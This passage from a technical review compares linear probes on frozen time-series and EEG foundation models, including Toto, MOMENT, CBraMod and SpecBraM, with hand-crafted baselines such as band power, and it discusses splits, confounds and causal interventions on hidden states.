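Each shifted window in the study also contains only one kind of change, whereas a real machine can drift and become noisier at the same time. Pandey and colleagues found that probes trained on series with a single concept were less accurate on series that combined two. In a separate test, the sum of two single-concept embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the combined series. These findings are compatible because even a small difference in direction can change a probe's prediction. Joint access in windows with one change may therefore not carry over to windows with several.

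The synthetic data may favour Chronos-2. Ansari and colleagues pretrained it partly on series built from random autoregressive processes and from combinations of trend, seasonality and irregular variation. AR(1) series with an added trend are close to what it was trained to forecast, although the test windows are not copies of the pretraining series and the model was never given their labels. Its lead could be smaller on data less like its pretraining data. The study compared the models only with hand-crafted features; adding a copy of Chronos-2 with untrained weights would help to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

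## Telemetry data: which labels a forecasting model adds to

With real data, nobody can vary one property at a time, so researchers have to probe for whatever labels come with the series. In October 2026, Mavani and colleagues did this for Toto on BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 telemetry series that Datadog released with the model. They took four labels from the benchmark's metadata:

- cadence: whether the interval between measurements is short or medium
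- metric type: a gauge (the latest measurement in each interval), a rate (events per second) or a distribution (a summary, such as a percentile, across many sources)
- domain: application usage, infrastructure or database
- number of parallel series: 1, 2–8, 9–32 or more than 32

Cohen and colleagues explain that Datadog had normalised each BOOM series using the first 90% of its points. This prevents a baseline from recognising disk usage simply by the large values of byte counts. It may also have made one of the feature baseline's six statistics, the share of exact zeros, uninformative. If the normalisation subtracts a mean, the zeros of an idle service become another constant. Mavani and colleagues did find that the share of zeros was nearly constant across windows.

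### Nine scores for each label

The study used five random splits of the series, each with 500 series for training, 421 for validation and 422 for testing. Each window needed 1,024 observations and the 64 that followed, which excluded 489 series, including all the daily and weekly ones. For each label, the researchers used validation data to choose among Toto's 39 candidate embeddings.

They compared the embedding with the linear probe on six statistics and with four raw-window models: boosted trees on 15 engineered features, a convolutional network, a small patch transformer, and a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which processes the window by frequency. They also probed the copy of Toto with random weights and another copy that kept the trained weights but ran the 12 layers in a shuffled order, which destroys the computation the layers learned to do together. The table gives macro-F1 averaged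 over the five splits.

| Representation or model | Cadence | Metric type | Domain | Parallel series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toto embedding | 0.766 | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.471 |
| Six statistics | 0.409 | 0.347 | 0.371 | 0.635 |
| Boosted trees, 15 features | 0.580 | 0.498 | 0.482 | 0.663 |
| Convolutional network | 0.545 | 0.431 | 0.432 | 0.959 |
| FNO | 0.633 | 0.366 | 0.381 | 0.961 |
| Patch transformer | 0.553 | 0.398 | 0.437 | 0.948 |
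| Toto, random weights | 0.547 | 0.398 | 0.362 | 0.250 |
| Toto, shuffled layers | 0.567 | 0.420 | 0.394 | 0.428 |
| Shuffled-label floor | 0.486 | 0.321 | 0.317 | 0.217 |

### Cadence

Toto's clearest advantage is on cadence. Its embedding beat the FNO by 0.133 ± 0.063 (a 95% t-interval over the five splits) and scored higher than all four raw-window models in every split. Training matters here, because versions with random weights or shuffled layers scored about 0.2 lower.

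Toto receives no timestamps, so it has to infer the cadence from the values. One possible clue is how much time a window covers. A window of 1,024 observations covers 2.8 hours at one measurement every 10 seconds, but 3.6 days at one every 5 minutes, which is long enough for a daily cycle to repeat. This would fit the FNO's lead among the raw-window models, since the FNO works on frequencies. It would also help to explain why the six statistics fail, because they use only the last 64 observations, which cover less than 11 minutes at the faster rate. Mavani and colleagues similarly suggest that cadence reflects regularities visible across the whole context, but they did not test this.

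Toto's training data may have helped too. According to *Toto 2.0*, 78.5% of the telemetry used to train the first version had a 10-second interval. For the second version, Datadog cut that share to 47.1%, so the cadence result may not carry over to the newer models.

### Metric type and domain

On metric type, the embedding beat the boosted trees by 0.047 ± 0.036, a much smaller margin, though it again led in all five splits. The interval treats the splits as independent. The Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping splits would make the intervals for both cadence and metric type about 2.3 times as wide, and both would then include zero. That correction is probably too severe here because the training sets overlap so little, but the metric-type result is still the less certain of the two.

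The embedding and the trees are roughly tied on domain. The embedding's average lead is 0.002 ± 0.040, and it scored higher in only two splits. The trees were more accurate in every split, averaging 0.573 against 0.534. The logistic probe gave rare classes extra weight during training, which tends to raise macro-F1 but lower accuracy, and this may explain some of the difference. The probe's fixed regularisation may also have lowered the embedding's scores.

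The domain labels limit how high any score can go. Cohen and colleagues had a language model assign them from metric names, and people then checked the results. A name can identify a database even when its request rate looks like that of any other service. Mavani and colleagues left out series that belong to several domains.

Toto's embedding still beats its random-weight copy by 0.122 on domain, so pretraining did make domain easier to predict with a linear probe. But 15 features predict it just as well without a foundation model.

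### Number of parallel series

The three neural raw-window models all scored about 0.95 on the number of parallel series. This label is almost explicit in their input, because each series has its own channel, unused channels are filled with zeros, and an extra channel gives the share of channels in use.

Toto scored 0.471, against 0.635 for the six statistics. This result is more informative because neither the statistics nor the trees receive the count directly, although the spread between parallel series gives them a clue to it. The probe on Toto used an average over the parallel series, which removes any explicit count.

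### Why the strongest baseline matters

The conclusion about Toto depends heavily on the baseline. The next table gives the embedding's lead over three of them.

| Label | Lead over six statistics | Lead over random weights | Lead over best raw-window model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | +0.357 | +0.219 | +0.133 |
| Metric type | +0.198 | +0.147 | +0.047 |
| Domain | +0.113 | +0.122 | +0.002 |
| Parallel series | −0.164 | +0.221 | −0.490 |

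Toto would appear to succeed on the domain label if the six statistics were the only baseline. It would also appear to succeed on the number of parallel series if compared only with random weights, although every baseline that uses the raw input beats it on that label.

The six statistics are an especially weak baseline for cadence. They score 0.409, while a probe on Toto's embedding trained on shuffled labels scores 0.486, so beating the statistics shows very little.

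A probe can score below the floor because macro-F1 is low when a probe puts nearly everything in one class. If a share p of the windows belongs to one of two classes and a probe always predicts that class, its macro-F1 is p/(1 + p), which is 0.33 for p = 0.5 and 0.41 for p = 0.7. The probe on six statistics may have done something close to this. Telemetry has extreme outliers, and after standardisation a few huge values can leave all the other windows close together on one side of a linear boundary. The floor also comes from a probe on Toto's embedding, and shuffled labels might give a different floor with six statistics.

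Mavani and colleagues recommend reporting the strongest input baseline separately for each label, because no single model is the strongest for every label. The FNO, for example, is the best raw-window model on cadence but the worst of the four on metric type and domain. The baseline should also be chosen using validation data, as it was here.

*When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of rare events in time series, found that linear probes on frozen forecasting models usually beat logistic regression on the raw input. On web traffic, however, every probe lost to boosted trees on the raw input, by a median of 0.115 on a score based on average precision. Using logistic regression as the only baseline would not have shown this.

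A linear model on raw values can be an especially misleading baseline when the property depends on products of values. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) probed nine forecasting models for the parameters of synthetic series. They could read the speed at which a series returns to its mean almost perfectly from the hidden states, while a linear probe on the raw input did no better than chance. This comparison shows that the models compute something nonlinear. However, a standard estimate of that speed is autocorrelation, which is computed from products of neighbouring values, and this single feature might predict the speed as well as the hidden states do.

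### Could one label stand in for another?

Labels in real data are often correlated. If most database series were rates, for example, a probe could score well on metric type by recognising databases. Mavani and colleagues measured these associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for labels that determine each other. It was 0.40 between domain and metric type, and about 0.05 between cadence and either of those labels.

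They then repeated the probes on subsets in which the other two labels were constant. To probe for cadence, they used only gauges from the infrastructure domain.

| Label | Subset | Toto embedding | Random weights | Six statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Infrastructure, gauge | 0.697 | 0.586 | 0.485 |
| Metric type | Application usage, short cadence | 0.502 | 0.395 | 0.371 |
| Domain | Short cadence, gauge | 0.406 | 0.350 | 0.376 |

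The forecasting model keeps its lead over both baselines on cadence and metric type in all five splits, so correlation with the other labels cannot explain all of that lead. Its lead on domain is less consistent, holding in four splits against random weights and in three against the six statistics.

The test sets are small, with 11 to 26 series per class, and the researchers did not retrain the raw-window models on these subsets. This leaves out the most important comparison for metric type, because the lead over the boosted trees was only 0.047 to begin with.

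The researchers also tested on a whole domain withheld from training and validation, varying the domain between splits. Toto's average macro-F1 was 0.654 on cadence and 0.281 on metric type, compared with 0.511 and 0.220 for random weights. The drop from 0.545 to 0.281 on metric type suggests that much of what the probe learned was specific to the domains it trained on, though the mix of classes also changes between the tests and may explain some of the drop.

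### MOMENT on the same splits

The researchers repeated part of the study with MOMENT Base.

| Label | MOMENT embedding | Random weights | Six statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.632 | 0.556 | 0.401 |
| Metric type | 0.499 | 0.452 | 0.351 |
| Domain | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.337 |
| Parallel series | 0.259 | 0.257 | 0.668 |

MOMENT's results resemble Toto's. It beats both baselines on cadence, metric type and domain in every split, but does much worse than the six statistics on the number of parallel series. On the labels where it wins, it beats random weights by only 0.03 to 0.08, so pretraining added much less than it did for Toto.

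The MOMENT replication included no raw-window models, but scores from the Toto study suggest that MOMENT would not have beaten them. The FNO scored 0.633 on cadence, and the boosted trees scored 0.498 on metric type and 0.482 on domain, so MOMENT would tie on two labels and lose on the third. The comparison is rough because those models received 1,024 observations and MOMENT received 512. The replication supports the claim that pretrained models make these labels easier to read than six statistics do, but it does not show that MOMENT adds anything to a good baseline.

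### One corpus and unknown overlap

These results all come from one company's telemetry. The intervals measure how much the scores vary across different splits of the same corpus, not across companies. Mavani and colleagues also applied one BOOM-trained probe, which predicts how strongly parallel series shift together, to public data on energy, weather and sales without refitting it. Its R² averaged −0.94 on one collection and −17.7 on another, far worse than predicting the mean. The fitted weights failed on the new data, but Toto's representation is not necessarily at fault, because a refitted probe might still work.

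It is also unclear whether Toto saw similar data in pretraining. Cohen and colleagues say they are certain there was no leakage, because the training data came from production systems and BOOM came from a separate staging environment, where engineers test software before release. Mavani and colleagues call the overlap unknown. The separation should prevent the same recording from appearing in both sets, but staging and production systems often run much of the same software, so Toto may have trained on series very similar to those in the test set.

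The results also depend on comparing a linear probe with nonlinear raw-window models. A nonlinear probe might recover more from Toto, and a better raw-window model might close the gap on cadence.

### Future bursts and the donor exchange

The researchers also probed for properties of future values. Future burstiness is the largest deviation of the next 64 observations from the window's median, divided by a robust measure of the window's spread (1.4826 times the median absolute deviation). If latency in the window has a median of 20 milliseconds and a median absolute deviation of 2, a later spike to 50 milliseconds gives a burstiness of 30/2.97, or about 10.

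A linear probe predicted bursts no better from Toto's embedding (R² of 0.106 ± 0.100) than from the six statistics (0.111 ± 0.066). A forecasting model might be expected to do well on this label, but bursts may be hard to predict from past values.

This label made it possible to test whether the forecast depends on what the probe reads. In each split, the researchers took 40 windows that were about to stay calm and mixed the hidden state of another series, the donor, into Toto's last layer. They did this once with a donor that was about to burst and once with a randomly chosen donor. If h is the original state and d the donor's, the mixed state is

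(1 − β)·h + β·d,

where β was 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If Toto used the direction that the probe reads, the forecast should become burstier with the bursty donor than with the random one.

The probe's reading moved in the intended direction for 65.5% of the windows on average, and for more than half in every split. The forecasts did not move the same way, as the bursty donor gave the burstier forecast in only 48% of cases at β = 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 39% at 1.

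This is weaker evidence against use than it may seem. The 65.5% is the same for every β because the probe is linear, so only the donors' own readings affect it. In about a third of cases, the probe's reading was not higher for the bursty donor than for the random one, which is unsurprising given its R² of 0.106. The random donors also differed from the bursty ones in other ways, such as domain and metric type.

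The outcome measure could also have missed a real effect. The researchers measured burstiness on the median of 16 sampled forecasts, and a median tends to hide spikes whose timing is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues describe a bursty series on which Toto's central forecast missed individual peaks but its predicted range reflected them. In *When, Not How Much*, probes beat the models' point forecasts at ranking events in 29 of 30 cases, but on two datasets the best score computed from the models' forecast quantiles beat most of the probes. Measuring the spread of the sampled forecasts would also be useful in the donor exchange.

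MOMENT gave a similar result with better-matched donors. The reading moved as intended in 59% of cases, but the forecast error was lower with the bursty donor in only 37% to 41%. Forecast error is an indirect measure, though, because a burstier forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Why a readable property may go unused

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, a and b, and the model's forecast is 3a. If b tracks burstiness, a probe can read burstiness perfectly, but changing b doesn't change the forecast. Real hidden states have hundreds of entries, and a network can carry forward information from its input that no later step uses.

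In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect a property that a language model did not need for its task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense examples, so tense could not help. Probes still identified tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes of encoders trained on mixed tenses scored 80% to 83%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

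Yang and colleagues found the same kind of gap in forecasting models, including the first version of Toto. They generated pairs of series with the same noise but a different value of one parameter, such as the slope of a trend, and compared the change in the forecast with the change implied by the generating equation. Across seven parameters and nine models, a probe estimated the parameter nearly as well as a reference estimator given the equation in 42 of the 63 combinations. The median forecast response over all 63 was only 0.46 of the change the equation implies. In five of the 42 combinations where the probe did well, the forecast moved in the wrong direction.

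Toto uses some readable properties much more fully than others. For trends, the readability score was 1.00 and the forecast response was 0.90. For a brief pulse, which is closer to a burst, they were 0.99 and 0.42. The donor exchange therefore cannot replace a test of cadence or metric type.

Most of the change that a parameter caused in the hidden state had no direct effect on the forecast. On average across cases, 99.6% of its squared length lay in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the forecast unchanged. This is partly because the state has 768 numbers and the forecast has only 16, so even a random change would have about 98% of its squared length in such directions. The state can therefore hold a lot of information that a probe can read but that does not directly affect the forecast.

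Changing hidden states can still steer forecasts. When Yang and colleagues calculated the change needed for a particular forecast and applied it directly, the median response was 1.00. In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) also steered the version of Toto used in the donor exchange. For a calm period of the NASDAQ-100 stock index, they replaced the mean and standard deviation of each hidden dimension over time with those from a market crash. This made Toto forecast a downturn, while the reverse replacement suppressed a downturn.

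Sanyal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model has a concept of a crash. But their 128-day windows give Toto only two patches, and the mean and standard deviation of two numbers determine everything about them except their order. The replacement therefore gave each dimension the crash period's own two values, sometimes swapped. Replacing the values this completely should make the forecast resemble the donor's, whether or not the model represents crashes as such. Sanyal and colleagues compared the result with the unaltered forecast. Mavani and colleagues used random donors, which help to separate the effect of the intended property from the effect of inserting another series.

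## EEG: spectral features against pretrained encoders

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp, usually a few hundred times per second. Its long-established simple baseline is band power, the strength of the signal in a few frequency ranges at each electrode. In 2026, several studies compared band power and related features with pretrained EEG encoders. The frozen encoders often did worse, most clearly at recognising imagined movements. But an encoder pretrained to predict band power did better than even a large set of spectral features at sleep staging.

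### From voltages to band power

Jeon and colleagues used five bands: 0.5–4, 4–8, 8–13, 13–30 and 30–75 Hz. Neuroscientists call them delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma. For one electrode, take N voltages x(0), …, x(N−1) with their mean removed and compute the power at each frequency k with a Fourier transform:

I(k) = |Σx(t)·e^(−2πikt/N)|² / N

Averaging I(k) over a band and taking the logarithm gives one feature. A five-second window at 200 Hz has 1,000 values, so the frequencies are 0.2 Hz apart and the alpha feature averages I(k) over 25 of them. With five bands and 22 electrodes, the baseline has 110 features.

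The same power also follows from the autocorrelations. Let c(h) = Σx(t)·x(t+h)/N, so that c(h)/c(0) is the autocorrelation at lag h. Then

I(k) = c(0) + 2Σc(h)·cos(2πkh/N),

where the second sum runs over lags from 1 to N − 1. A 10 Hz rhythm sampled at 200 Hz repeats every 20 values, so its autocorrelation peaks at lags 20, 40, 60 and so on. The cosine for 10 Hz peaks at the same lags, and the products add up to a large I(k). Band power therefore draws on every lag. The three lags in Stats+Dynamics-LR would cover only 15 milliseconds of this signal, less than a sixth of one cycle.

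The logarithm suits a linear probe because subtracting log alpha power from log theta power gives the log of their ratio, which the probe could not compute from the raw powers. If an amplifier multiplies an electrode's voltage by a, all five features for that electrode shift by 2·log a, and the shift cancels out if the probe's five weights for the electrode sum to zero.

Band power is a natural baseline because many EEG labels concern rhythms. Sleep scoring relies partly on delta and alpha activity, and imagining a movement changes rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz. *SpecBraM* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical argument. If a short recording is stationary Gaussian noise and the state of the brain affects only its spectrum, the phases of the Fourier components carry no information about the state. If the spectrum is also flat within each band, the band powers keep all the information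 about the state in those frequencies. The random error in a log band power has a variance of about one over the number of frequencies averaged, so its standard deviation for the alpha band above is about 0.2, however strong the rhythm is.

Real EEG also contains spikes, blinks, stimulus-locked responses and phase relations between electrodes. Band power discards their timing, so an encoder has the most room to outperform it on tasks that depend on timing.

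### Six frozen encoders under one protocol

In October 2026, Jeon and colleagues compared five public models (LaBraM, CBraMod, EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba) and one of their own. They used the same five-second windows, data splits and logistic regression for every model, and used validation data to choose which layer of each model to probe. They also computed band power from each model's preprocessed input and probed a random-weight copy of each model.

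The table gives results on four tasks, with the pretrained model's score before the slash and the random copy's after it. P300 is a brain response that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare or relevant stimulus.

| Representation | P300 detection (ROC-AUC) | Sleep, 5 stages (balanced accuracy) | Emotion, 8 classes (macro-F1) | Motor imagery, 4 classes (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.768 / 0.703 | 0.596 / 0.461 | 0.165 / 0.139 | 0.344 / 0.288 |
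| LaBraM | 0.742 / 0.684 | 0.527 / 0.479 | 0.168 / 0.136 | 0.354 / 0.301 |
| EEGPT | 0.588 / 0.641 | 0.552 / 0.584 | 0.151 / 0.154 | 0.278 / 0.379 |
| LUNA | 0.615 / 0.568 | 0.568 / 0.593 | 0.165 / 0.174 | 0.316 / 0.344 |
| LuMamba | 0.628 / 0.581 | 0.565 / 0.601 | 0.162 / 0.167 | not run |
| The team's own model | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.366 / 0.360 | 0.147 / 0.142 | 0.370 / 0.365 |
| Band power (range over inputs) | 0.589 to 0.594 | 0.511 to 0.520 | 0.177 to 0.190 | 0.514 to 0.516 |

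Band power outperforms the encoders most clearly on motor imagery, where it scores 0.14 above the best one. No frozen model beat it on two other motor imagery benchmarks either. EEGNet, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, reached 0.552, so the windows do contain the signal. In a separate check on three other datasets, a nonlinear probe rarely helped the encoders, so the linear probe is probably not the main reason they score lower.

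Band power also beat all six models on emotion, but every score was low. Band-power probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.117, so band power carries some information about emotion. Its score ranged from 0.168 to 0.220 across only three splits, so its small lead over the best encoders is uncertain.

On sleep, five of the six encoders beat band power, but pretraining was often not the reason. Randomly initialized copies of EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba scored 0.024 to 0.035 higher than the pretrained versions on sleep, and slightly higher on emotion. These gaps are too small to show that pretraining hurt, because two random copies of the same architecture differed by 0.030 on average on other datasets, and once by 0.115. CBraMod is the clear exception, since pretraining added 0.135 to its sleep score.

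P300 detection depends on timing, which band power discards, and five of the six encoders beat band power on this task. Pretraining also raised the scores of five of the six, by 0.032 to 0.065.

### What choosing layers on test data costs

On three further datasets, Jeon and colleagues measured how much higher each model would have scored if they had chosen its layer on test data instead of validation data. The difference averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model, dataset and initial weights, and the largest was 0.191. In nine combinations, the intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but the one chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer.

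Most of the penalty comes from APAVA, an Alzheimer's dataset with only four people in its test set. The published values average 0.075 there, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on the two motor imagery datasets. The average penalty is also larger for pretrained models (0.047) than for random copies (0.021). Choosing layers on test data would therefore have exaggerated both the benefit of pretraining and the models' performance against band power.

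The upward bias from picking the best of several noisy scores explains only part of the 0.034. With few validation subjects, a researcher may also choose a layer that is truly worse. On APAVA, the LaBraM layer chosen using validation data scored 0.113 below the output layer on the test data.

### A fault in the researchers' own model

The study began because band power outperformed the team's own model. On Lee2019, a two-class motor imagery dataset, a probe on the model's output scored 0.507, barely above guessing, while band power scored 0.741. Probes at earlier stages reached 0.708, so the later stages were losing most of the usable signal.

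The researchers later found a second fault close to the input. The model passes each electrode's signal through 64 filters, designed for bands between 2 and 100 Hz. The code divided both the filter frequency and the time index by the sampling rate, but the formula needs only one of them divided. As a result, each filter passed only frequencies below a limit of between 0.24 and 0.73 Hz. Frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz made up 14% of the signal's power before filtering and 0.58% after.

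Probing alone would not have revealed the second fault. During development, adding these filters had raised the probe score on Lee2019 from 0.538 to 0.715, slightly above band power in the same test. Slow voltage changes apparently also distinguish the imagined movements. The faulty model had the best frozen score of the six on all the motor imagery and P300 tasks, though its developers had used Lee2019 to guide its design. The low output score showed that something was wrong, but finding the faulty filters required measuring which frequencies they passed.

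### Fine-tuning changes the result

Fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights for the task instead of only training a probe. Jeon and colleagues compared band power with the best of their six models after fine-tuning. The scores are ROC-AUC, except for BCI IV 2a, where they are accuracy.

| Dataset and task | Band power | EEGNet | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA, Alzheimer's disease | 0.951–0.985 | 0.723 | 0.959 (EEGPT) |
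| BCI IV 2a, motor imagery, 4 classes | 0.484–0.491 | 0.482 | 0.351 (CBraMod) |
| Lee2019, motor imagery, 2 classes | 0.733–0.743 | 0.796 | 0.848 (CBraMod) |
| TUSL, slowing of brain activity | 0.645–0.690 | 0.535 | 0.758 (CBraMod) |
| TUAB, abnormal recordings | 0.853–0.855 | 0.863 | 0.874 (LaBraM) |

The best fine-tuned model outperforms the band-power features on three of the five datasets, Lee2019, TUSL and TUAB, and the Lee2019 win is the strongest. TUSL and TUAB come from the Temple University Hospital collection, which also supplied pretraining data for most of the models, so the encoders may have been pretrained on those recordings. Taking the best of six models also favors the encoders. On APAVA, the best model falls within the range of the band-power scores. On BCI IV 2a, it scores far below them, and tuning the learning rate raised CBraMod only to 0.440 in a single run.

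Lee2019 also shows that a frozen linear probe can miss much of the benefit of pretraining. CBraMod scored at most 0.545 frozen and 0.848 fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the same architecture from random weights gave about 0.61, so pretraining added 0.237 to the fine-tuned score. It added only about 0.03 to the frozen score.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between frozen and fine-tuned models in a larger benchmark, *OmniEEG-Bench*. They tested ten models on 58 tasks from 54 datasets. Five of the ten ranked above EEGConformer, a task-specific network, when frozen, and seven did after fine-tuning. BrainOmni ranked first among the frozen models but was not among the top three after fine-tuning. These are average ranks, so they don't show how much accuracy improved. The benchmark also has no band-power baseline, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuned models beat spectral features in general.

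### Stronger features and clinical recordings

Plain band power is a modest baseline, and some encoders might beat it but lose to a better set of features. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested five frozen encoders against two sets:

- The simple set has relative band power, spectral entropy, three Hjorth parameters per electrode and two summaries across electrodes, which makes 173 features for 19 electrodes.
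- The enhanced set adds wavelet energy, measures of irregularity and scaling, and coherence between electrodes, for a total of 291.

The first Hjorth parameter is the variance. The second, mobility, is the standard deviation of the signal's first differences divided by the standard deviation of the signal. It is roughly √(2(1 − r(1))), where r(1) is the lag-1 autocorrelation. The third is the mobility of the first differences divided by the mobility of the signal.

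The table gives ROC-AUC in percent for logistic regression on the spectral features and on the encoder representations. It excludes encoders whose pretraining data overlap with, or closely resemble, the test data. For example, it omits BIOT, which scored 87.5 on seizures but was pretrained on the same dataset.

| Task | Simple features | Enhanced features | Best eligible encoder | Encoder minus better feature set |
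|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not (CHB-MIT) | 70.0 | 71.5 | 79.3 (REVE) | +7.8 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 80.6 | 83.5 | 83.6 (BIOT) | +0.1 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 67.1 | 64.3 | 76.7 (REVE) | +9.6 |
| Awake or asleep (Sleep-EDF) | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.3 (CBraMod) | −0.3 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (CAUEEG) | 72.0 | 70.9 | 67.7 (BIOT) | −4.3 |

The enhanced set, though larger, does worse than the simple set on three of the five tasks. A researcher who ran only the enhanced set would conclude that CBraMod beats the features on sleep.

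REVE has large leads on two tasks, but both are uncertain. The 95% interval for its lead on the two dementias runs from −3.2 to 23.4 points. On seizures, boosted trees with the enhanced features narrowed its lead to 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. REVE beat randomly initialized copies of itself by 10.2 points on seizures and 19.3 on the dementias, which suggests that pretraining helped on both tasks.

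The seizure comparison leaves out an obvious feature, amplitude. Zare standardised each electrode's signal in every four-second window before computing either the features or the embeddings. The variance is then nearly the same in every window, so the first Hjorth parameter contributes almost nothing. Seizures can produce very large voltages, so a baseline that included the original amplitude might do better. This could no longer be tested with the stored data.

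### A Korean hospital and a problem with units

CAUEEG contains recordings from a hospital in Seoul. Zare used it as an external test because earlier benchmarks had not included it, but trained and tested every probe within CAUEEG, so the test does not measure whether a probe trained on one hospital's recordings works on another's. With the best of three classifiers for each representation, the encoders scored between 0.527 and 0.677, the simple features 0.734, and the enhanced features 0.736.

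Some recordings in the main comparison may come from the same patient. In a separate test without known patient overlap, simple features still beat REVE, 0.717 to 0.565.

The result for REVE may partly reflect a mismatch in units. The frozen model received these recordings in volts, without the standardisation that Lu and colleagues list as normal for its input. Versions of REVE adapted on other EEG data received microvolts and scored about 0.70, even when Zare had scrambled the labels used for adaptation. The classifiers also differed, so the size of the units' effect is unclear. The mismatch might help explain why a copy of REVE with random weights scored 0.667 on this dataset while the pretrained model scored 0.570. The adapted versions still scored lower than the simple features.

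Zare also trained probes to tell whether a recording came from CAUEEG or an Alzheimer's dataset. All five encoders scored 1.000. With shuffled labels, the average scores fell to between 0.488 and 0.506. If researchers combine datasets so that most patients come from one hospital and most controls from another, a probe can appear to diagnose the disease when it is only picking up differences between the hospitals.

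However, the perfect scores are weak evidence about the encoders. Zare had standardised one dataset and not the other, so the standard deviation of the input alone would probably separate the two. REVE still scored above 0.999 in a further test with both datasets standardised and limited to the same frequencies. Other differences in preprocessing remained, so that test needs a feature baseline too.

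### An encoder that beats rich spectral features

Xie and colleagues trained a transformer, SpecBraM, to predict the log energy in five narrow frequency bands for hidden stretches of EEG. They also trained the same architecture to reconstruct the waveform. They compared the two models with band power and a rich spectral feature set on two sleep datasets. The rich set contains, for each electrode, log power at 1 Hz intervals from 0.5 to 45 Hz, relative band power, the Hjorth parameters and several other statistics. The table gives balanced accuracy with frozen encoders.

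| Representation | ISRUC, all labels | HMC, all labels | ISRUC, 1% of labels | HMC, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBraM | 0.792 | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.685 |
| Same architecture, waveform target | 0.775 | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.613 |
| Same architecture, random weights | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.542 | 0.515 |
| Rich spectral features | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.747 | 0.674 |
| Five-band power, log and relative | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.707 | 0.624 |
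| LaBraM | 0.752 | 0.632 | 0.680 | 0.574 |
| CBraMod | 0.728 | 0.619 | 0.660 | 0.539 |

SpecBraM beats the rich features by 2.8 and 2.0 points with all the labels, and by a little over one point with 1% of them. The search selected the strongest penalty it tried for the rich features' probes, so a wider search might narrow the lead slightly. This is still good evidence that a frozen encoder can add to a strong spectral baseline. MantisV2 also beats Catch22+ on average on EEG.

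The pretraining target accounted for much of the difference. When the same network was pretrained to predict the waveform, it beat the rich features on ISRUC with all the labels but lost to them on HMC. It also lost in both tests with 1% of the labels. Predicting the waveform requires predicting phase, which is mostly random over such short stretches. Predicting energy avoids this problem and matches what sleep scorers look for.

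The length of the window also matters. Jeon and colleagues used only the central five seconds of each 30-second sleep epoch, and band power scored about 0.51 on ISRUC. Xie and colleagues averaged features from three ten-second windows, and power in five bands scored 0.742. CBraMod's score rose less between the two studies, from 0.596 to 0.728, so it was above band power in the first and below it in the second. The probes differed in other ways too, but a longer recording does give a less noisy estimate of power.

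Xie and colleagues reported the comparison with hand-crafted features only for sleep. On motor imagery and depression, the energy target had no clear advantage over the waveform target. On vigilance, which they measured by eye closure, removing frequencies below 4 Hz raised SpecBraM's correlation with the label from 0.565 to 0.619. They suspect that large voltages from eye movements had masked weaker changes in brain rhythms, but they did not test this directly.

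### Removing features from the representation

Simple features can match an encoder's score even if the encoder doesn't use them. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tests whether encoders use such features by training probes to predict them from the hidden states, then removing them from those states. The study covers three fine-tuned models, five tasks and 63 hand-crafted features, which gives 945 combinations, or units.

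For each unit, the researchers first trained ridge regressions to predict the feature from each layer. In 847 units, a regression predicted the feature accurately enough to continue. For these units, they removed the directions of the hidden state that covaried with the feature, ran the rest of the network unchanged and measured the drop in the network's test score.

For a feature that is a single number, this removes one direction. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, whose covariances with the feature are 3 and 4. The direction to remove is (3, 4) divided by its length, which is (0.6, 0.8). A state that differs from the mean state by (2, 1) extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units along this direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). After every state is adjusted this way, neither entry covaries with the feature, and a linear probe fitted to the same data can do no better than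 predict the feature's mean.

A unit passed the study's causal criterion if it met four conditions:

1. A probe could read the feature on validation data.
2. The lower limit of the interval for the drop in test score was above zero.
3. The drop remained significant after correction for testing 63 features.
4. The drop was larger than the one from removing random directions, equal in number to the feature's summary values.

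Of the 945 units, 648 passed. This is good evidence that the models depend on directions related to these features, but weaker evidence that they use each feature individually, because many of the features are strongly correlated and removing one also removes part of the others. The random control is also lenient. In a hidden state of 200 numbers, a random direction contains 0.5% of the variance on average, while a direction that covaries with a feature usually contains more, so removing it may do more damage simply because it changes the state more. Because the models were already fine-tuned, the results also do not show which features they learned in pretraining.

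The researchers then trained a logistic regression on only the confirmed features for each model and task. They measured how much of the model's advantage it recovered:

(score with confirmed features − score with random features) / (model's score − score with random features).

For CBraMod on sleep, this is (0.754 − 0.179)/(0.779 − 0.179), or about 96%. The average over all 15 combinations of model and task was 79.3%, with values from about 99% on depression to 56% on stress. Because the random features are noise, the percentage is roughly the share of the model's advantage over guessing, which is a much easier standard than matching an untrained encoder.

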